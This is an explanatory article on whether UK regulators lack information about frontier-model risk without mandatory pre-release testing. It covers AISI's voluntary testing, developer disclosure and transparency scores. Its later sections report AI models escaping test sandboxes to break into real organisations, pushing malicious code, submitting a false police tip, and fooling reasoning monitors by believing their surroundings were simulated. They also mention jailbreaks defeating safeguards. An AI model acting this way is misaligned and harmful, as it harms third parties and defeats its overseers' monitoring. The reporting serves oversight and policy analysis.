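# Does the lack of mandatory AI safety testing before release leave UK regulators without information about model risk?

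## Who oversees AI models in the UK, and what does the law require before release?

No single body regulates artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom, and no UK law requires a company to test a general-purpose AI model before releasing it. Regulators for areas such as data protection, finance, medicines and broadcasting apply the laws they already enforce when a business or public body uses AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests many of the most capable models, often before release, with their developers' consent. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful models, but by December 2026 ministers had not brought one to Parliament, and the business secretary had spoken against legally requiring tests before release.

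The debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The developer is the company that builds the model. The deployer is whoever uses it in a product, service or decision, and is often a different organisation in a different country. If a British lender uses an American company's model to sort loan applications, the American company is the developer and the lender is the deployer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the lender, but it did not supervise the model's development, and nobody needed its permission to sell the model.

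Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. The leading developers do this and usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. But British law does not require them to run these tests, let the government run its own, or give it their results.

### What the regulators do

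A regulator here means a public body with legal powers over firms in its field. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a law firm's guide current to spring 2026, lists the laws that already apply to AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies data protection law where a system processes personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority apply their rulebooks to banks and insurers that use AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 to AI in medical devices. Employers who use AI to hire or manage people must also comply with the Equality Act 2010. CMS rates the UK a medium legal risk for AI businesses because regulators may differ in how and when they enforce the law.

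Some of these laws impose conditions before a product reaches the market. For example, a manufacturer must show that a medical device meets the rules before selling it, whether or not the device contains AI. But that duty covers the device and its stated medical purpose, not every other use of a general-purpose model that the device may be built on.

Ministers call this arrangement regulation at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended it on 28 April 2026 in a written answer to an MP who had asked about the merits of independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2026). Narayan replied that, because AI is a general-purpose technology, regulators should deal with "the vast majority" of systems at the point when someone uses them. In a debate in December 2025,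 he had argued that the risk relates to that point and that "tractable action is most feasible" there (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

This approach makes sense because the same model can draft a school newsletter or screen job applicants, and only the second use can unlawfully deny someone a job. The employer is also within reach of British law, whereas most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. But the deployer did not build the model and may know little about how it behaves outside the deployer's own trials, so a regulator that questions only the deployer may learn little about that behaviour.

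A government minister defended "context-specific regulation" in the House of Lords on 16 July 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). One peer objected that regulating AI sector by sector leaves too little accountability and transparency, and asked whether an AI bill would fix this. The minister answered that the government would keep looking for gaps in the law and act if necessary.

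The phrase "the vast majority" leaves room for exceptions. The obvious exception is the small group of frontier models whose risks do not belong to any one sector, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The government promised legislation for these models in 2024. No regulator has been given responsibility for them in the meantime, and the state's work on them before release is done mainly through AISI.

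### What AISI does, and what it cannot do

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that it employs more than a hundred technical experts. These experts study whether models can help with cyber-attacks or with making chemical and biological weapons, and whether people could lose control of them. AISI passes what it learns to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre.

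AISI is not a regulator. It cannot block a release, impose a fine or compel a developer to grant access to a model. It relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, and they can refuse without breaking the law.

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping users develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The minister, Narayan, cited the Procurement Act 2023, which lets public bodies avoid risky suppliers, and legislation that protects against chemical and biological incidents (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2026). Excluding a supplier from government contracts does not stop it from releasing a model to the public, and Narayan named no power that would.

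The other exchange took place on 8 July 2026, when Narayan gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no statutory authority to obtain models before release. Narayan did not dispute the lack of authority but argued that it mattered less than the result. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were letting AISI evaluate their closed models before deployment, and he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access by statute. He said Britain had obtained it by using "state capacity as the driver of the outcome", meaning that the companies cooperate because AISI's staff are good at the work. He saw no reason to replace a working mechanism with an untried one, though he did not rule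 out a statutory footing later. Maynard then said that Britain could not stop the models from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan agreed, and added that it could not stop capable open models from China either.

His argument is serious, but it concerns what AISI can see. It doesn't address what information reaches the ICO, the FCA or the MHRA, none of which took part in the tests. In committee evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan described AISI as a complement to the regulatory regimes that gives a deeper understanding of models before deployment. He told members that AISI often speaks to representatives of Ofcom, but he did not describe any obligation on AISI to pass its results to regulators, or on developers to allow it.

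### From the 2023 white paper to December 2026

The policy is older than the present government. By 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI regulation, ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy in which existing regulators would govern AI lightly where people used it and leave the underlying technology alone. A white paper of March 2023 gave the strategy its form. It contained five principles for regulators to apply:

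- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress.

The principles had no statutory force. CMS explains that ministers decided against a general AI law with a single regulator because they thought it would hold back innovation and slow the response to new technology.

Frontier models were then covered separately by voluntary commitments. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several governments and leading developers agreed that states should take part in testing new models before and after release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, to define when a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A company that broke either commitment would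 face embarrassment but no penalty under UK law.

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and seemed ready to go further. In that month's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government intends to pass, the new government said it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. On 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered an MP who had asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory. Clark wrote that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation* (2025) records, but did not say whether the legislation would require tests.

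The answers later changed. In October 2025, Narayan was asked to assess the effect of mandating such tests and replied that AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025). In January 2026, he declined to speculate about legislation in future sessions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation* (2026). The same month, the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI, as a minister told the Lords in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

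In the last months of Starmer's premiership, CMS noted that ministers had repeated their intention to legislate but had not yet made formal proposals. It is therefore hard to say what the law would have required, including whether it would have made testing compulsory or let regulators see the results.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI and led on AI policy. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and AISI, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) explains that the culture department took over online safety and all of the government's oversight of Ofcom. The business department gained AI adoption and emerging technologies. Narayan kept the AI brief and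 began attending Cabinet without full Cabinet rank.

Ball worried that Burnham had spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to manage it. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) gave this worry some early support, reporting that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one. The reorganisation changed little in law for regulators, because their powers come from Acts of Parliament and did not depend on DSIT. But the institute that tests frontier models and the ministers who oversee Ofcom are now in different departments.

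By the autumn, ministers were speaking about AI risk much more urgently. Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that humans must remain in control of the technology, and set out four principles (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Two of them concern information: developers should be open about what they know and report incidents rapidly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories. Burnham plans to pursue the principles through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. For now, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering AISI's help with evaluation. The domestic bill mentioned in that document covers the cyber security of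 essential services and, as described there, contains no duty to test AI models.

In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* called for legislation, including on access to models. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could leave Britain without access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

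### Three claims in one question

To ask whether the lack of mandatory testing leaves regulators without information is to run three separate claims together:

- developers have no legal duty to test a general-purpose model before release
- regulators lack information about the model's risks as a result
- a duty to test would give them that information.

UK law does not require developers to test AI models for safety before release, but regulators may still learn about a model's risks from its system card, from AISI, from a foreign authority to which the developer must report, or by legally requiring a deployer to provide information. The important measure is the information gap, meaning the difference between what a developer knows about a model's risks and what a public authority knows at the same time. The size of this gap can vary between authorities. For example, AISI may find a weakness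 a week before release, while the FCA may not hear of it until a bank has been using the model for a year.

A duty to test might not give regulators the information they need either. A law could require a developer to run tests but let it keep the results private. If the law did require disclosure, the results might go only to AISI, or they might not cover the risks that a particular regulator handles. Evidence that a model refuses to help with a nerve agent is no use to an ICO official who needs to know whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. Later sections examine whether regulators lack information and whether a duty to test would supply it, starting with what developers know before release that outsiders do not.

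## What do developers know about a model before release that outsiders do not?

A developer spends months training and testing a frontier model before release, and has records of this work that nobody else has. It knows what data it used, how earlier versions behaved, which tests the model failed and what happened when its own staff used the model. Outsiders depend mainly on the system card, which the developer writes.

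Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, describes the safety tests that Anthropic ran before release, including tests of how the models behave when users try to break the company's rules. It also covers "reward hacking", where a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly, and Anthropic's search for signs that the models might act against their developer's intentions. The card contains a lot of information, but Anthropic decided what to include, and a reader cannot tell from the card what the company left out.

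### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they made public about their main general-purpose model, with one point available for each of 100 items. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 its use after release.

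The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, since 55 of the items were new and only nine stayed the same. The mix of companies also changed. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power and energy use in 2024 but later stopped.

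The table gives the percentage of items that five large developers disclosed on the topics closest to safety, according to Wan and colleagues.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25 | 8 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 31 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
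| Safeguards built into the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Monitoring after release | 57 | 71 | 43 | 29 | 0 | 43 |

These scores describe models from the first half of 2025, which their developers have since replaced. The scores also count only public information, so AISI may have seen more than the developers published.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards, the predecessors of system cards. Over 90% of the cards covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories critical to safety. Of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the most detail on safety.

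Measurements like these show whether a developer wrote about a subject, not whether it tested the model well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. It adds that some relevant information exists only in a developer's internal records.

### What the developer holds at each stage

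A developer knows which websites it copied for training data, which collections it licensed, how much text it generated with other models and what it filtered out. These records could help the ICO find out whether a model was trained on personal data, or help explain why it works less well for some groups. But eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subjects of their data, and only IBM named its licensed sources.

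Companies that build on another developer's model can also lack information about it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that developers of models anyone can download and adapt rarely disclose, in any standard form, whether they trained them on another model's output. A British firm that adapts one of these models may therefore not know where the model's patterns of refusal or judgement come from.

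Developers could share more about their training data without publishing all of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the lowest level, a developer would list the topics and sources it excluded and any material it included that has dangerous uses. A higher level would let evaluators search the data under controlled conditions.

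During training, a developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, which it can test to find out when a behaviour appeared and whether further training made it worse. After several of its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic used records of this kind to look for the origin of one model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. In an assessment of 9 September 2026, Anthropic reported that the tendency did not increase over the training runs it examined and that it found no single cause. An outsider could not have done this without Anthropic's records. Only about half of the companies in the transparency index publicly describe the stages of training.

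One of the models that broke into outside systems was an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so a model it uses only internally may never have one.

The developer then runs its main safety tests. It knows the exact questions and settings, how many attempts it made and which results it decided not to report. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. A model that has already seen the test questions may score better than its real ability warrants, but no company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

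Public documents also contain little information about some risks that Ofcom handles, such as child sexual abuse material. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and this material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Their developers may have good safeguards, but Ofcom could not use a card to confirm this.

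Developers test a model's safeguards as well as the model itself. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In the transparency index, eight companies listed the safeguards in their models, five matched them to particular risks, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well they worked. None gave outsiders what they would need to repeat the tests.

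Developers have good reason to keep some of this private, because a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard would help anyone who wanted to defeat it. But a regulator can learn a lot from a failed test. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the most serious break-in. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and that reasoning led the monitors to the same conclusion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that companies could remove sensitive details from such results or restrict who reads them.

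Finally, the developer has logs of its tests and of its staff's use of the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) drew on both. It described models running commands on an outside server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

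Some of the events in these logs are near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Anthropic's system cards have included examples of risky behaviour, such as a model using low-level access to a computer to search for users' login details. Until recently, readers had little guidance on which events a company would mention. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it was setting up a regular process, with criteria for what it would report and when. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour the same month, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). These reports give outsiders more information than the system cards did, but both companies still choose what to include.

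### Why a developer might disclose without a law

Developers might reveal most of this anyway. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that nearly all sellers who can prove the quality of their product at no cost will do so, because buyers think badly of a seller that stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose four developers have models with risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, where a higher score means more risk. Each developer knows its own model's score and wants outsiders to think it is low. Outsiders know the four scores, but not which model has which. If a developer doesn't disclose its model's score, outsiders assume it is the average of all the undisclosed scores.

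If all four developers stay silent, outsiders assume each model has the average risk score of 25. The models with scores of 10 and 20 then look riskier than they are, so their developers publish. The two remaining scores, 30 and 40, average 35, so the developer of the model with a score of 30 publishes too. Outsiders can then work out that the last model's score is 40, so they learn all four scores without a law requiring disclosure.

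The result changes if publishing has a cost. Suppose it is as bad for a developer as eight extra points of risk:

- The developer with a score of 10 publishes, because 10 plus 8 is 18, which is better than 25. The average of the silent group rises to 30.
- The developer with a score of 20 publishes, because 28 is better than 30. The average rises to 35.
- The developer with a score of 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it at 38, which is worse than 35.

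The developers of the two riskiest models therefore do not publish, and outsiders give both models a score of 35, which is too high for one and too low for the other. If the cost were more than 15 points, nobody would publish, since even the developer of the safest model would prefer to be given the average score of 25.

Wan and colleagues point out that a company that reports risks may make itself easier to sue, and that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. But publishing test results that show what a model can do helps to sell it. These incentives may explain why 12 companies published capability results and only four published risk test results at release.

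The argument also assumes that outsiders can check what a developer tells them. If they cannot, the developer with a score of 40 can claim a score of 10, and so can everyone else. Outsiders then learn nothing from the claims and go back to giving every model 25. This hurts the safest developer most because it cannot prove that its model is safer. Much of what system cards report is close to uncheckable, because only one company in the index publishes risk tests that others can repeat.

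A further assumption is that every developer has a result to publish. Suppose the developers of four more models, with the same spread of risk, never ran the test, and outsiders cannot tell who did. Publishing is again free. The developers with scores of 10 and 20 still publish. The models without published scores are now those at 30 and 40 and the four untested ones, which average 25, so the group's average is about 28. The developers with scores of 30 and 40 would look worse if they published, so they stay silent, and outsiders treat the riskiest model as only slightly worse than average.

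A developer that expects a bad result from a safety test can gain by not running it, because it can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of the risk. British law does not stop developers of general-purpose models from doing this.

The transparency scores fit the versions with costs and unchecked claims better than the simple version. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish almost everything, but IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so the model is well below the frontier. The three most transparent companies also sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

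### How quickly companies disclosed the incidents of 2026

Events in July 2026 tested how voluntary disclosure works when the news is bad. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

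On 4 August, AISI reported another incident, this one from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta confirmed a case the same month, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported a case involving Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

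This sequence looks a little like unravelling, since each disclosure made it more awkward for the remaining companies to stay silent. But the other companies also learned from OpenAI's report what to look for, and Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it looked. Outsiders also cannot tell how many companies, if any, searched, found something and kept quiet.

Anthropic published enough dates to show where the time went.

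| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The four break-ins happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company database containing several hundred rows of live data.

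The affected organisations knew no more than the public. Anthropic had reached two of the first three by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model used a form to submit an invented tip about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

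Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", though most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

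### What companies hid, disclosed late or did not know

Companies openly withhold some information. Most choose not to publish what is in their training data, for example. In its October report, Anthropic also left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These accounts show no sign that Anthropic concealed an incident after finding it, but they come mostly from Anthropic itself. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff to investigate the four break-ins. That should give outsiders a better basis for judging.

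Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, and the fourth between one and six weeks after, depending on when in August it found it. These delays would matter to an authority that needed to warn other firms quickly, although they are short compared with the months in which nobody knew about the incidents.

Speed also affected the quality of the information. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models appeared to believe that the targets were part of the exercise. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It added that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. A regulator that relied on the July account might have asked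 only about network settings when it also needed to ask about the models.

But the longest delays occurred because Anthropic had not noticed evidence in its own logs. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January break-in. Anthropic found the break-in in August while preparing records for METR, then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Software selected 9.2 million of these for a Claude model to review, and the model found no other case as serious.

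A developer can therefore have information about a model in its test logs for months without noticing it. A rule requiring Anthropic to hand over everything it knew in June 2026 would not have revealed any of the four break-ins, but a rule requiring it to check its test logs might have. All four happened in the kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before release, yet its pre-release audits did not reveal that its models could behave this badly. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, and expects that other gaps remain.

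## What does voluntary testing tell the government, and what happened when access stopped?

AISI gives the British government its own evidence about a frontier model, so ministers do not have to rely only on what the developer publishes. The developer gets help from specialists who are good at finding weaknesses. Either side can end the arrangement, and part of it stopped in September 2026 because the US government asked American companies to hold their new models back.

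### How AISI tests a model

AISI can test a new model only if the developer agrees, and the developer decides when AISI gets access and in what form. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding.

The form of access matters because AISI often needs a version of the model that the public cannot use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers turned off before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. With these filters off, AISI could measure what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. In a September 2025 account of earlier work, OpenAI described giving AISI two things that ordinary customers do not get: prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have little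 or no training to refuse requests.

Testers usually have little time. When AISI and its American counterpart reported on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they warned that their time and resources had been limited. METR, an independent evaluator, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through the company's programming interface, according to METR (2026). It worked without pay and called its evaluation preliminary. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. AISI's terms may be better, but a tester that depends on the developer's consent is in a weak position to ask for more time.

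AISI's tests mostly fall into four areas:

- **Cyber-attacks.** The model tries to break into practice machines or into a mock company network, known as a cyber range.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The model answers technical questions and helps with laboratory problems, and AISI compares its answers with those of human specialists.
- **Autonomy.** AISI checks whether the model could copy itself to other computers, or whether it acts outside its instructions.
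- **Safeguards.** AISI's staff try to get dangerous help from the protected model. They often look for a universal jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards on almost any forbidden subject.

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise, as other models had done in July. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate everything the tested model interacts with. For example, if Astra sends a command to a server, another model writes the server's reply. Astra's actions therefore had no effect on real systems.

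AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can fix problems before release and publish some of the results in its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the release. Its contents list shows two AISI sections, one on whether the model behaves as intended and one on how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Together they take up about three of more than 70 pages. AISI published its own account of the attack simulations, with a technical report, on 28 September, when Astra had been on sale for 25 days.

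### What the tests have found

By December 2025, when AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models. Models at that point completed about half of the cyber tasks that AISI rated as apprentice level, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, though finding one was getting harder. Experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

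OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that it had strengthened its safeguards in response to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses from AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports, citing the technology department's annual report, that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The total does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed in time. Regulators may also never hear about weaknesses that have been fixed, because neither the developer nor AISI has much reason to publicise them.

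The figures from 2025 are now well out of date. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a well-defended organisation and that AISI calls its hardest to date. Cyber ranges often contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to discover a real way in, and both succeeded. AISI turned off their cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

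In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the target relies on, 29.2% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it engaged in unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

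In the overview of its system card, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developer intended. It reported that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI found in its simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack a stranger's software. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was simulating its staff's coding work, while AISI put the model in a hacking exercise and removed the controls. But someone who read only the overview might have concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to make such an attack.

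Between 25 and 28 July, models in AISI's cyber exercises acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two exercises. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept its code. AISI believes that no harm resulted.

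The government's own testing had put outsiders at risk because AISI had left internet access on and turned the cyber safeguards off. AISI disclosed this a week after the exercises ended. After replaying the scenario, it published a further investigation in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

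Customers were already using both models when this happened. In late June, the US government had allowed each company to supply its model to a small group of approved organisations (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). AISI can therefore discover serious behaviour after a release as well as before one, so continued access may matter as much as early access.

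### What AISI does not look for

AISI concentrates on dangers that could affect national security or kill large numbers of people. It gives much less attention to bias, meaning systematically worse outcomes or higher error rates for one group than for another. Ministers chose this focus, and when they renamed the institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would not decide what counts as bias or discrimination.

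MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a different emphasis in May 2024, when they published *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, their last report before that year's general election. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said alongside the report that "biases may not be detectable in the construction of models", so testers would need to look harder at what models produce.

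Developers run some tests for bias. Anthropic included "bias and integrity" among its standard evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and reported that the model performed about as well overall on these evaluations as its predecessor. AISI's published work on Astra and Zero Energy provides no independent check on a result like this. An AISI test of the same model's hacking ability would not reveal whether Anthropic's bias tests used the wrong questions for British job applicants or borrowers.

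There is a case for this division of labour. Bias often depends on how a deployer uses a model and whose data it processes, so the ICO or the FCA may be able to test for it once the model is in use. Safeguards against biological attacks need to be tested before an attack happens. Each new subject would also take some of AISI's experts away from the work they do best. But as a result, early access, the main privilege the British state has obtained, produces almost no evidence about bias, which several regulators have a legal duty to police.

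### The first complaints about access

Doubts about voluntary access began within months of AISI's creation. The leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to have their models tested before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had still not given the institute access.

The following month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although such testing was supposed to be a major part of its work. The committee called on the next government to publicly name any developer that had refused access and report its reasons.

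Publicly naming the company was the strongest penalty available without a new law. Naming might work on a company that sells to cautious businesses or wants government contracts, but it gives AISI nothing to test. It also requires the government to embarrass a company whose goodwill it will need to test its next model.

Access improved soon afterwards. By the end of 2024, AISI had published results from pre-release tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models, which it ran jointly with the American institute.

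### The request from Washington

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as "the same model with more permissive safeguards", went only to vetted users. Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which follows a report in the Financial Times.

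*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had given similar bodies in the United States access to the model. The company's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and mentioned talks with the US government about widening access. The Cabinet Office did not complain in public and told reporters that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

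On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model.

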